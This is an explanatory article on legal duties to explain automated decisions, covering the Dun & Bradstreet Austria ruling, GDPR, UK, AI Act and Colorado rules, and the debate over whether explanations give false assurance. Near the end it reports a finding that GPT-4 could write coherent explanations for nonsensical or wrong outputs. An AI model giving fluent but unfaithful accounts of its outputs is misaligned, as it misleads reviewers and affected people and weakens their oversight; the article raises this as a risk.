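# Explanation Requirements for Automated Decisions: The Risk of False Assurance and the Case for Process Requirements

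## Automated decisions and the laws that require them to be explained

An explanation requirement is a legal duty to tell someone why a software system produced its output, or how an organisation reached a decision after receiving that output. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all have such duties, most of them for decisions about matters like credit, jobs and housing. Some cover only automated decisions, which software makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Others also cover decision support, where a person considers the software's output before deciding. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much protection the explanations give. Some fear false assurance, which means people trusting a safeguard more than its effect justifies.

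### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers, because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

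Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK only a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had led to a refusal over €10 a month. An Austrian federal court found for CK in October 2019. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the judgment because it considered that the company had done enough, and CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court asked an expert what the company had to disclose to her. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also give CK a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

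On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. However complex the process, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet that standard. For a credit profile, the court suggested, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their GDPR right to contest it.

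This falls short of the expert's list. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the company's account. The Court of Justice confirmed her right to check the personal data behind the score and said that the company must explain the mismatch between the two results. It did not grant her the formula or other people's scores to test the explanation against. If a company invokes trade secrets or the privacy of third parties, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person sees. The Court held that EU law precludes Austria's rule that trade secrets generally defeat access. The person therefore gets an explanation she can understand, but the information an expert would need to check it may go only to the authority or court.

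Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting came after the refusal and did not match the calculation behind it. Software now generates after-the-fact accounts of a model's output, called post-hoc explanations, using either a separate method or the model itself. One type, feature attribution, gives each input a share of the output, so a rejected applicant might learn that her address counted for more than her age. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the outcome, which is close to what the judges suggested for CK. The expert's list concerned the calculation itself, and a lay person could use it only with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the model computed. On the Vienna court's reading of the facts, the account that CK received had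 very low fidelity.

Other safeguards regulate what the organisation does without trying to help the person understand the decision. A process requirement is a duty to follow and record set steps, such as testing, logging and review, when building or using a system. A logging duty, for instance, would have preserved the profile that the phone operator relied on, whatever the company later told CK. Four-eyes review requires two people to each check and approve a decision before it takes effect. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require this for some uses of remote biometric identification.

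### Who owes an explanation to whom

Data protection law places the duty to explain on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Newer AI laws place it on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system to make or support decisions, and add duties for the provider that develops or sells the system.

| Law | Who owes it | To whom | What | Since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
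| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditor | Applicant who meets a refusal or other adverse action | Specific principal reasons | 1970s |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Controller | Person subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, on request | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Controller | Person subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention, a way to contest | 5 February 2026 |
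| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditor | Consumer whose credit assessment involves automated processing | Clear and comprehensible explanation, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Deployer | Consumer with an adverse outcome | Plain-language description of the decision and the system's role | 1 January 2027 |
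| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | What the deployer needs to interpret and use the output | 2 December 2027 |

These laws differ most in how much human involvement exempts a decision. The GDPR's scope is narrow. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, allowing them where a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The duty to explain the logic applies to these solely automated decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubted whether such a right would be effective, partly because so many decisions are not solely automated. They also worried about the wording, because the binding text of Article 22(3) mentions human intervention, expressing a view and contesting the decision, while the word "explanation" appears only in recital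 71, part of the preamble. The 2025 ruling largely resolved the worry about wording by reading the right into Article 15(1)(h), but the scope remains narrow.

In cases like CK's, one company calculates the score and another turns the customer away, so each can say that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice had already broadened what counts as an automated decision on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court had suspended CK's case to wait for this judgment. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the agency, which knows how the score was produced, while the phone operator probably does not. But the duty depends on how heavily the recipient relies on the score, so a lender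 whose staff really do weigh other evidence can still argue that it is only using decision support.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive, unlike the GDPR, does not require the decision to be "solely" automated. Under Article 18(8), which applies through national laws from 20 November 2026, a consumer can request an explanation whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The creditor must explain the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, and the consumer can then state a view and ask for a review. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the directive's wording is similar enough to the GDPR's to make the GDPR an important guide to what the explanation should contain, though it concedes that not everyone accepts this. If the argument is right, the Dun & Bradstreet standard will also apply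 to credit decisions in which a loan officer made the final decision.

Britain has moved the other way. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part. Articles 22A to 22D define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and they keep a strict restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations may take other significant decisions automatically if they give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK safeguard refers to "information", while the EU's recital refers to an "explanation". The 2025 ruling does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

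American credit law is older and requires reasons instead of logic. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that turns an applicant down must state the specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule applies whether a person or a model made the decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued a circular telling creditors that the complexity of their models did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In 2025 the Court of Justice took the same position on complexity in CK's case, but the bureau withdrew its circular that year. The statute and regulation remain in force, so creditors must still give specific reasons, but the bureau no longer officially states that a model's opacity is no defence.

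Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), extends beyond credit to education, employment, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers any decision that a system's output "materially influences", so the duty to explain remains even if a person signs off on the decision. Within thirty days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and tell the person how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The person can also ask for corrections and, where commercially reasonable, for human review.

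That list does not include the reasons for a decision. A rejected tenant in Denver may learn that a named product scored her using rental and court records, but not what in those records counted against her. The attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, which could fill some of the gap. The act also protects trade secrets more than European law does. A deployer that withholds information on this ground must tell the consumer, but need not give the material to a court or authority for checking. Consumers cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and will usually have to allow sixty days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The start date was still uncertain in May, when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reviewed the act, because a pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI might delay it.

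Some data protection laws do not require automated decisions to be explained. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act entitles people to a summary of their data and how it is processed, but not to any information about a decision.

### What the EU postponed in the AI Act

The two explanation duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, are meant to work together. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Article 86 requires the deployer to give an affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) observes that the deployer could build the Article 86 explanation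 from material the provider supplies under Article 13.

Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education and access to essential services. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from the trade federation Leaseurope, notes that the list also includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. It therefore applies mainly to decision support outside consumer credit, such as a recruiter working from a ranked list of candidates.

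Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council postponed part of the act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and member states that had not yet set up their authorities. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The delay includes Article 13, in Section 2, and Article 26(11), in Section 3, which will require deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

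Article 86 is not among the postponed duties. It belongs to Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so it keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), had given consumers the same date before the amendment. People in the EU have therefore formally had this right for four months.

It is much less clear whether people can use the right to an explanation in Article 86. The right depends on the output of a "high-risk" system, and Article 6(2), which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A deployer can therefore argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. Someone seeking an explanation can reply that Annex III already lists the systems by their use, and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 when they rewrote the timetable but did not.

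The deployer's reading seems stronger, because another provision supports it. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. As worded, this limit covers every duty in the act, including those in Article 86. An employer that buys a screening tool in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might therefore owe rejected candidates no explanation under Article 86, even in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

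A deployer that wanted to honour Article 86 today, despite the legal doubt, would have no right under Article 13 to the provider's help and would have only draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For now, a person in the EU who wants to know why a system marked her down should rely on the GDPR or, for a loan, on the Consumer Credit Directive.

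### The affected person, the reviewer and the regulator

Most of these duties serve the affected person, who hears about the decision after it has gone against her. She needs to know what influenced the decision, in words she can understand, and whether she has grounds to object. The judges in CK's case had such a person in mind when they preferred a short explanation to a formula.

A reviewer is the employee who sees the output before the decision takes effect, or reconsiders it after a complaint, and has to judge whether it is wrong in that case. Article 13 of the AI Act and Colorado's definition of meaningful human review are both for the reviewer's benefit. In Colorado, the reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the system's intended use, its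 material limitations, its categories of inputs and the principal factors behind the output. Colorado gives the person refused no express right to those factors.

A regulator often uses a single decision as a starting point for checking whether a system treats people lawfully over thousands of cases. It can demand material that an individual could not use or would not be allowed to see. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the personal data and information it needs for its tasks, and its staff are bound by professional secrecy, which is why the Court of Justice of the European Union could send trade secrets there. The expert's list in CK's case, which includes the formula and a year of other people's scores, is evidence suited to a regulator. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives similar powers to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises certain AI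 systems, including those that run on the same company's general-purpose model. The office can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and its inspectors can question staff on site and record the answers. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request risks a fine.

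## The case for requiring explanations

Defenders of explanation requirements give four independent reasons for them. The reasons concern either the person who receives the decision or the people who make it, and different reasons call for different kinds of explanation.

### Knowing what to challenge

The most familiar argument is that people cannot correct or contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Public authorities in many countries have a duty to give reasons. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) calls this the principle of motivation and says its purpose is to let citizens understand a decision so that they can contest it. A prisoner who does not know what counts against him, for example, can only write a general plea. British judges applied similar thinking in *Doody* (1993), where the House of Lords quashed the Home Secretary's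 decisions on how long people with mandatory life sentences had to serve before parole became possible. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases*, the minister had to let prisoners make written representations, tell them which factors he would consider and disclose his reasoning.

The same is true of credit decisions. A bank might refuse a woman a €15,000 car loan because its model marked her down for an unpaid €3,200 phone bill, which is in her credit file but belongs to someone with a similar name. The bank could send her a general notice saying that its automated system considers income, existing debts and payment history, and that she did not meet its criteria. The notice would be accurate, but it wouldn't help her because it doesn't mention the phone bill. She might assume her salary was too low, wait a year for a raise, and be refused again.

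A specific reason would be that the system counted an unpaid debt of €3,200, which a phone company reported in March 2025. The applicant knows she was never that company's customer, so she can get written confirmation of this, have the credit agency correct the file and ask the bank to score her again. If the bank adds that it would have approved her without the debt, she also knows that the effort is worthwhile, because the bank would not have rejected her over her income anyway.

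A copy of her file, which data protection law already entitles her to, would often be enough to expose a plain factual mistake like this one, although she would have to read every entry without knowing which ones mattered. The philosopher Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that access to data is not enough when the dispute is about reasoning. Suppose the phone bill really is hers, but she withheld payment because the company kept charging her after she cancelled. The file is then accurate, and her complaint is about what the bank inferred from it. She cannot make that complaint until she knows that the bank drew the inference.

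### Discipline on the decision-maker

Having to write down reasons may also improve the decision itself. Mendes's *The Foundations of the Duty to Give Reasons and a Normative Reconstruction* traces the duty to give reasons in EU law to the treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community, when none of the six founding states had a general obligation of that kind. The duty now covers all EU legal acts. In 1963 Advocate General Roemer, advising the Court of Justice on a dispute over tariff quotas, said that it forces officials to give "careful consideration to the conditions giving rise to the decision".

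The duty to give reasons also seems to prevail throughout Europe's national administrative procedure acts, according to della Cananea and Parona (2024) in *Administrative Procedure Acts in Europe*. But *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) notes that British administrative law contains no general duty to give reasons, though withholding them can be unlawful when a lot is at stake. British courts still review how officials reached their decisions, so requiring reasons is not the only way to discipline a public body.

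Lawyers have mostly asserted the effect on officials without measuring it. Mendes finds that the EU courts have barely developed this side of the duty, and that the few references to it in the literature seem to come from Roemer's remark.

It is also unclear whose behaviour the duty can improve when software makes the decision. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, accept that giving reasons makes people slower and more careful, but argue that this benefit depends on a human making the decision. A model's output is the same whether or not someone will later run an explanation tool on it. Defenders can reply that the duty makes the organisation more careful instead. A lender that must name its reasons in every refusal letter has to find out what drives its refusals. Its managers may then drop an input that they would not want to defend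 in writing, such as the customer's postcode, but only if someone at the lender reads the reasons.

### Accurate systems and worse decisions

Buijsman argues that explanations help people benefit from a system's accuracy. Opponents of explanation requirements often say that accuracy is what counts, and that people are better off with an opaque system if it makes fewer mistakes than a doctor or a loan officer. Buijsman replies that in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the system's accuracy helps only if that person follows the output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. An output without an explanation gives them little basis for telling which is which.

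People can rely on automated systems too much or too little. Buijsman cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from software. Recruiters whose software was 85% accurate did worse than those whose software was 75% accurate, and spent less time and made fewer clicks. In another study, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews and could revise their answers after seeing the output of an 86% accurate system. They kept their original answer in 72% of disagreements and ended up 53.9% accurate, compared with 55.5% for people without the system.

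These results show that a more accurate system need not produce better decisions, but neither comparison tests whether explanations would have helped. Buijsman concedes that studies of feature attributions and counterfactual explanations find little or no improvement in people's decisions. He thinks this is because such explanations don't improve people's understanding of the system. He also cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance, which means following a system's output when it is wrong. If he is right, the argument favours explanations that a reviewer can use, and gives little support to a law that the standard tools would satisfy.

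He also accepts that this argument permits an opaque system if it still produces better final decisions. He proposes changing the software's role. At one health insurer, a system automatically pays claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing any AI advice. Nobody has to explain the model to a rejected customer, because an employee made the decision and can explain the reasons for it.

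### Reasons for people who plan their lives

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people are owed reasons as agents, whether or not anyone has made a mistake. She bases this on their interest in informed self-advocacy, her term for the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and hold them to account for mistakes. One of her examples is a teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues had lost their jobs partly because of scores from a complex, proprietary model that nobody the teacher could find was able to explain.

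On the account Vredenburgh adopts, this interest supports a right to explanation only if it is weighty and under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and the burdens they impose are tolerable. She thinks the interest is weighty where institutions are hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid them, as with courts, welfare offices and much of the labour market. Such institutions can fairly hold people to rules only if those people had a chance to learn them.

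To show why less information is not enough, Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and they may learn that a test or credit score counted against them without being able to tell that it is a poor guide to how well they would work. Vredenburgh concludes that they also need to know why the decision-maker thinks the score is relevant.

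The right she proposes would therefore require decision-makers to state their rules, the main reasons for them, and general facts about what people can do to meet them. She does not ask for the causal history of each decision, and she distinguishes her proposal from counterfactual explanations like those the Court of Justice later suggested for credit profiles. The woman refused a car loan would learn how the bank treats unpaid debts and why, but she might still need the specific reason for the decision to discover the phone bill.

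Knowing the general rules of an automated system is sometimes enough to correct its mistakes. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, and it issued false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

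One objection to requiring explanations is that simple ones may be too crude to use, while personal ones may be too expensive to produce. Vredenburgh proposes keeping the explanations general and giving people free experts to help apply them. She cites a pilot in Indiana that automated welfare eligibility. People received denial notices for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. She would rule out an opaque system altogether if its decisions impose serious harms or withhold something people are entitled to, and those people have no way of learning how to meet the rules.

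Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that the duty to explain is owed to the whole political community, because citizens who authorise power must be able to tell whether officials and companies are using it legitimately. Lazar also says that people need justified understanding and that the mere feeling of understanding is not enough, so an explanation that only reassured them would be inadequate.

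### What the law asks of people and could ask of AI

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) looked to the explanations American law already demands of people for guidance on when a duty to explain should apply and what it should contain. It found that society generally expects an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when somebody could do something about an error, and when there is reason to suspect an error. Grounds for suspicion include an improper input, different results in two similar cases, or a decision-maker with an incentive to behave badly. The three conditions are matters of degree, so strong suspicion can justify an explanation even where the harm is small.

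Legal rules on explanation vary a great deal. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must explain it so that the defendant can challenge any error. A jury need not explain its verdict, partly because public accountability might push jurors towards popular but legally wrong decisions. American law holds a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a badly designed product, regardless of its reasons for the design.

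Relying on applicants to suspect an error works poorly in credit decisions. The woman with the wrong phone bill has no particular reason to suspect one until the bank tells her about the debt. American credit law avoids this problem by requiring lenders to give specific reasons for every refusal.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. A company can often answer these by changing the model's inputs and watching the output, so it doesn't have to examine the model's internal workings or reveal them. For example, an examiner can find out whether race affected a loan decision by running the same application again with only the race changed.

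The same approach makes fidelity measurable. If *f* is the model, *x* is an applicant's data and *e* is the simple rule the company offers to explain her result, then the explanation is locally faithful when *e*(*x′*) = *f*(*x′*) for every *x′* that equals *x* or differs from it only slightly. A regulator could count how often the rule and the model agree and set a minimum. An interpretable model can itself be the rule. The bank in the car loan example can tell the woman whether the debt was decisive without using an approximation, by deleting the phone bill from her data, updating any totals that include it and running the real model again.

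Explanation requirements have practical limits. A doctor can often reconstruct her reasons months later, but a company has to design its system to store the information it will need to explain a decision. Some inputs, such as image pixels, do not correspond to concepts people use, and nobody can test the influence of a factor the company never measured. Engineering costs may also lead companies to choose models that are easier to explain but less accurate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that AI should, for the time being, meet roughly the standard of explanation that the law sets for people, which would stop decision-makers from using software to avoid explaining their decisions.

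### Which arguments need a faithful explanation

Fidelity matters most when a person wants to correct or challenge a decision. If the bank names the woman's income when the phone bill was decisive, she never finds the mistake. In the reverse case, she clears up the debt and is refused again. Fidelity matters less where a court will overturn a decision because the stated reasons are inadequate, as the EU courts frequently did in their early years, according to Mendes. The person can then win by showing that the stated reason is inadequate, whatever the software computed.

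Vredenburgh's argument doesn't require explanations to be as precise. People can plan using rules that are approximately true of a system, and using facts about what helps borrowers repay their loans, which are not about the model at all. But she considers false explanations useless or harmful, because people who act on them get no closer to their goals. The published rules must therefore at least match how the system treats most applicants.

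A reviewer deciding whether to overrule an output usually needs fidelity too, because without it the stated reasons can look sound while the output rests on something else. She doesn't need it when she can check the explanation herself. For example, a worked solution to a logic puzzle is right or wrong however the software found it, but few hiring or credit decisions can be checked this way.

When an official makes the decision and writes the reasons, the argument from discipline depends on her having to think them through before she decides. It therefore holds even if her explanation does not accurately describe how the model works. Accuracy does matter if managers use explanations to examine their own software, since misleading explanations will lead them to fix the wrong thing.

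### Replies to the critics

Defenders of explanation requirements see the vague, misleading or useless explanations that critics point to as a reason to set standards for good ones. Doshi-Velez and colleagues asked policymakers for guidelines to ensure that explanations are faithful to the system. Lawmakers can also specify what an explanation must contain. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a user's post must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which rule the post broke and why, and how the user can seek redress. Even so, *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites studies that found large differences between platforms in the statements they submit to the EU's public database. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) argues that systems that cannot be adequately explained should be kept out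 of high-stakes decisions.

The other reply, to those who would rely on procedures instead, is Vredenburgh's observation that an appeals process is useless if people do not know whether they should appeal. Suppose the bank tests its model every year, logs every score and has two employees approve each refusal. Better testing might reduce the number of mismatched files, but when one remains, both employees see an unpaid phone bill and a low score that seems to follow from it. Only the applicant could tell them at once that the bill is not hers, but nobody has told her it is in her file.

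## The case that explanation requirements give false assurance

Critics of explanation requirements worry less that the explanations will be useless than that people will believe them. An applicant who gets no reasons at all knows that she is in the dark. If she gets a fluent but wrong reason, she may stop asking, and so may the bank's managers and the regulator. The critics differ in emphasis, but their case comes down to four premises:

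1. Lawmakers require an explanation without setting a test of whether it is true.
2. Organisations supply the cheapest explanation that satisfies the law.
3. Readers take the explanation as a sign that the decision, or the system behind it, is sound.
4. Reassured readers put less effort into other checks, such as testing the system or reading the applicant's file.

If all four hold, a requirement meant to protect people could leave them worse off than no requirement at all.

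### What a plausible explanation is worth

Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 loan decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. The bank's explanation tool produces a plausible explanation for 95% of the right decisions and 90% of the wrong ones. (The figures are invented.) A loan officer will then see plausible explanations for 855 right decisions and 90 wrong ones. When she reads one, the chance that the decision is wrong is 90 in 945:

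P(wrong | plausible) = (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

The chance was 10% before she read the explanation and is about 9.5% now, so she has learned almost nothing from it, however convincing it was.

How much a plausible explanation should reassure us depends on how much more often the tool produces one for right decisions than for wrong ones. If the tool produced plausible explanations for only 45% of the wrong decisions, seeing one would halve the chance of error, from 10% to 5%. If it produced them equally often for right and wrong decisions, seeing one would not change the chance of error and so would be no reason for reassurance.

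A worthless explanation is harmless if the loan officer ignores it, but it can persuade her to skip a file she would otherwise have read. Suppose 1,000 files contain 100 errors, and she catches 60% of the errors in the files she reads. If she reads them all, she misses 40 errors. If plausible explanations persuade her to skip 945 files, and the 55 she still reads contain 10 errors, she catches six and misses 94. Applicants would have to use their explanations to get 54 errors corrected just to make up for the files she skipped.

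The value of an explanation also depends on who reads it. The woman with the wrong phone bill in her file can spot the mistake in an explanation that looks ordinary to the loan officer. The false-assurance argument is therefore much stronger for readers like the loan officer than for readers like her.

### The "bait and switch"

Lawmakers promise people the reasons for a decision, but Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that people are given reasons drawn from a different model. The leading tools fit a second, simpler model that roughly reproduces the opaque model's output, and the organisation presents the reasons drawn from it as if they were the real ones. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "fool's gold" and "insincere-by-design".

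The main example is an imaginary law school that selects students by their undergraduate grades and their score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. On invented data for 150 students, a simple formula makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network, but nobody can state its rule simply, so the school explains it with a straight line that matches it closely for average applicants. An applicant with an excellent LSAT score of 175 would conclude from this line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. She could reapply with a 3.2 and be refused again.

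The school could instead fit a separate line for each applicant, as the explanation tool LIME does. Babic and Cohen think this makes matters worse, because two applicants who compare their letters may find that neither rule accounts for both results. This objection seems weaker, because if the network's boundary is curved, better grades help some applicants more than others, and accurate explanations should differ. The school misleads people only if it presents one applicant's rule as the rule for everyone.

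Babic and Cohen also compare the tools to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner he was denied because he lacks one. If they had all worn blue T-shirts, that would have fitted the cases equally well, but nobody would have believed it was the reason. The diploma is more misleading because it sounds plausible, and the prisoner may spend months earning one that makes no difference.

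The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that people are owed a justification, which need not be the actual cause of the decision. On this view, a bank may cite an applicant's low income if that would be a legitimate ground for refusal, even if its model relied on something else. Babic and Cohen reply that such a reason does not help the applicant plan and can hide discrimination. They imagine a racist judge who justifies harsh sentences for Black defendants by their lack of remorse, which is an acceptable reason in each case, but never uses that reason against white defendants. Babic and Cohen accept that courts have to settle for justifications because human judges often cannot report their real motives. They see no need to do the same when an organisation has an interpretable model and can report the actual calculation.

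The "bait and switch" criticism applies to tools that approximate a model, but not to a bank that deletes the phone bill from the applicant's data and runs the real model again. Babic and Cohen propose a presumption in favour of interpretable models, not a ban on opaque ones. An organisation could overcome the presumption with evidence that an opaque model suits the task better. They would consider a stricter rule for criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, even if it meant some loss of accuracy.

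### Authority without the other functions of reasons

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues explain why a poor explanation might still impress people. They identify four functions of giving reasons in law: improving the decision, helping people challenge it, respecting the autonomy of the people involved, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. In their view, explanation tools largely fail at the first three. The tools have no effect on the model's calculation. They often produce a chart that a lay person needs an expert to interpret, and even the expert gets only a clue to the real cause. It is also doubtful that a machine-generated text can show respect for anyone.

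Explanation tools may still be very effective at strengthening authority. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with a justification that had no real content. A judge who gives reasons deserves some of the authority she gains, because she had to think the reasons through and a higher court can test them. A company that uses an explanation tool can gain the same authority without either constraint.

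*Lost in Translation*, a longer article by Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), adds that the company often has interests opposed to the reader's, as a lender does when it writes to a rejected applicant. The company can usually choose among several defensible explanations and send the one least likely to cause trouble. The article also cites a 2017 survey of several decades of research on explanations, which found that work on showing people how a system operates had levelled off or declined, while work on winning users' trust and persuading them had grown sharply. The survey covers what researchers studied, so it provides little evidence about how explanations affect people.

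Their warning about language models is more troubling. They cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 could write coherent explanations even for nonsensical or wrong outputs. In the loan example, a tool with this ability would raise the share of wrong decisions that come with a plausible explanation, so a loan officer would learn even less from seeing one.

### The transparency fallacy

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, use the term "transparency fallacy" for the illusion that a right to explanation gives people a remedy. They compare it with consent to data collection, which was once a real protection. Online, consent now usually means accepting a privacy policy that people do not read and cannot negotiate, and it mostly legitimises whatever the company wanted to do. They fear that explanations will become a similar formality.

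Edwards and Veale argue that few ordinary people use their existing right to see the data that companies hold on them, and that those who use it effectively are mainly journalists and insiders who know how the company organises its data. They add that an explanation of one decision is poor evidence of discrimination, which may become visible only across all of a system's users. They warn that hype about the right to explanation could still persuade people that no other remedies are needed.

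Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, describe how explanations could displace disclosure, a stronger check. They distinguish disclosure, which lets outsiders see original material such as documents and datasets, from communication, in which an organisation describes material it keeps hidden. Explanations are a form of communication. The organisation decides what to tell people, and no outsider checks whether the account is accurate. If lawmakers accept explanations as transparency, disclosure starts to look redundant and secrecy becomes easier to defend.

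The loss would matter even to people who cannot read a dataset, because journalists, parliaments and campaigners can use such material on their behalf. Busuioc and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities' algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials told victims who challenged the system that they could not access its inputs. Even a well-written explanation to each family would not have revealed the pattern, because seeing it required comparing many families.

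Busuioc and colleagues were writing about the draft AI Act. The Court of Justice has since addressed part of their complaint by ruling, in CK's case, that an authority or a court can check a company's explanation against its trade secrets. But that check depends on someone disputing the explanation, and a person who finds it convincing has no reason to dispute it.

### What each reader gets wrong

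Deployers often buy explanation software as an add-on. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) examined products on sale in spring 2024 and found that most did not interact meaningfully with the underlying model. One start-up, Arthur AI, had raised $42 million in 2022 and advertised "in-depth explainability" for image-recognition systems. Its programming reference showed that the product used LIME, but its documentation did not set out the method's advantages and disadvantages.

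Managers at a bank that buys such a tool may see it cite low incomes and high debts, as they expected, and conclude that the model works. Chung and colleagues fear this kind of false confidence. The managers have compared the model with their own intuitions, but they have not tested whether the people it accepts repay their loans.

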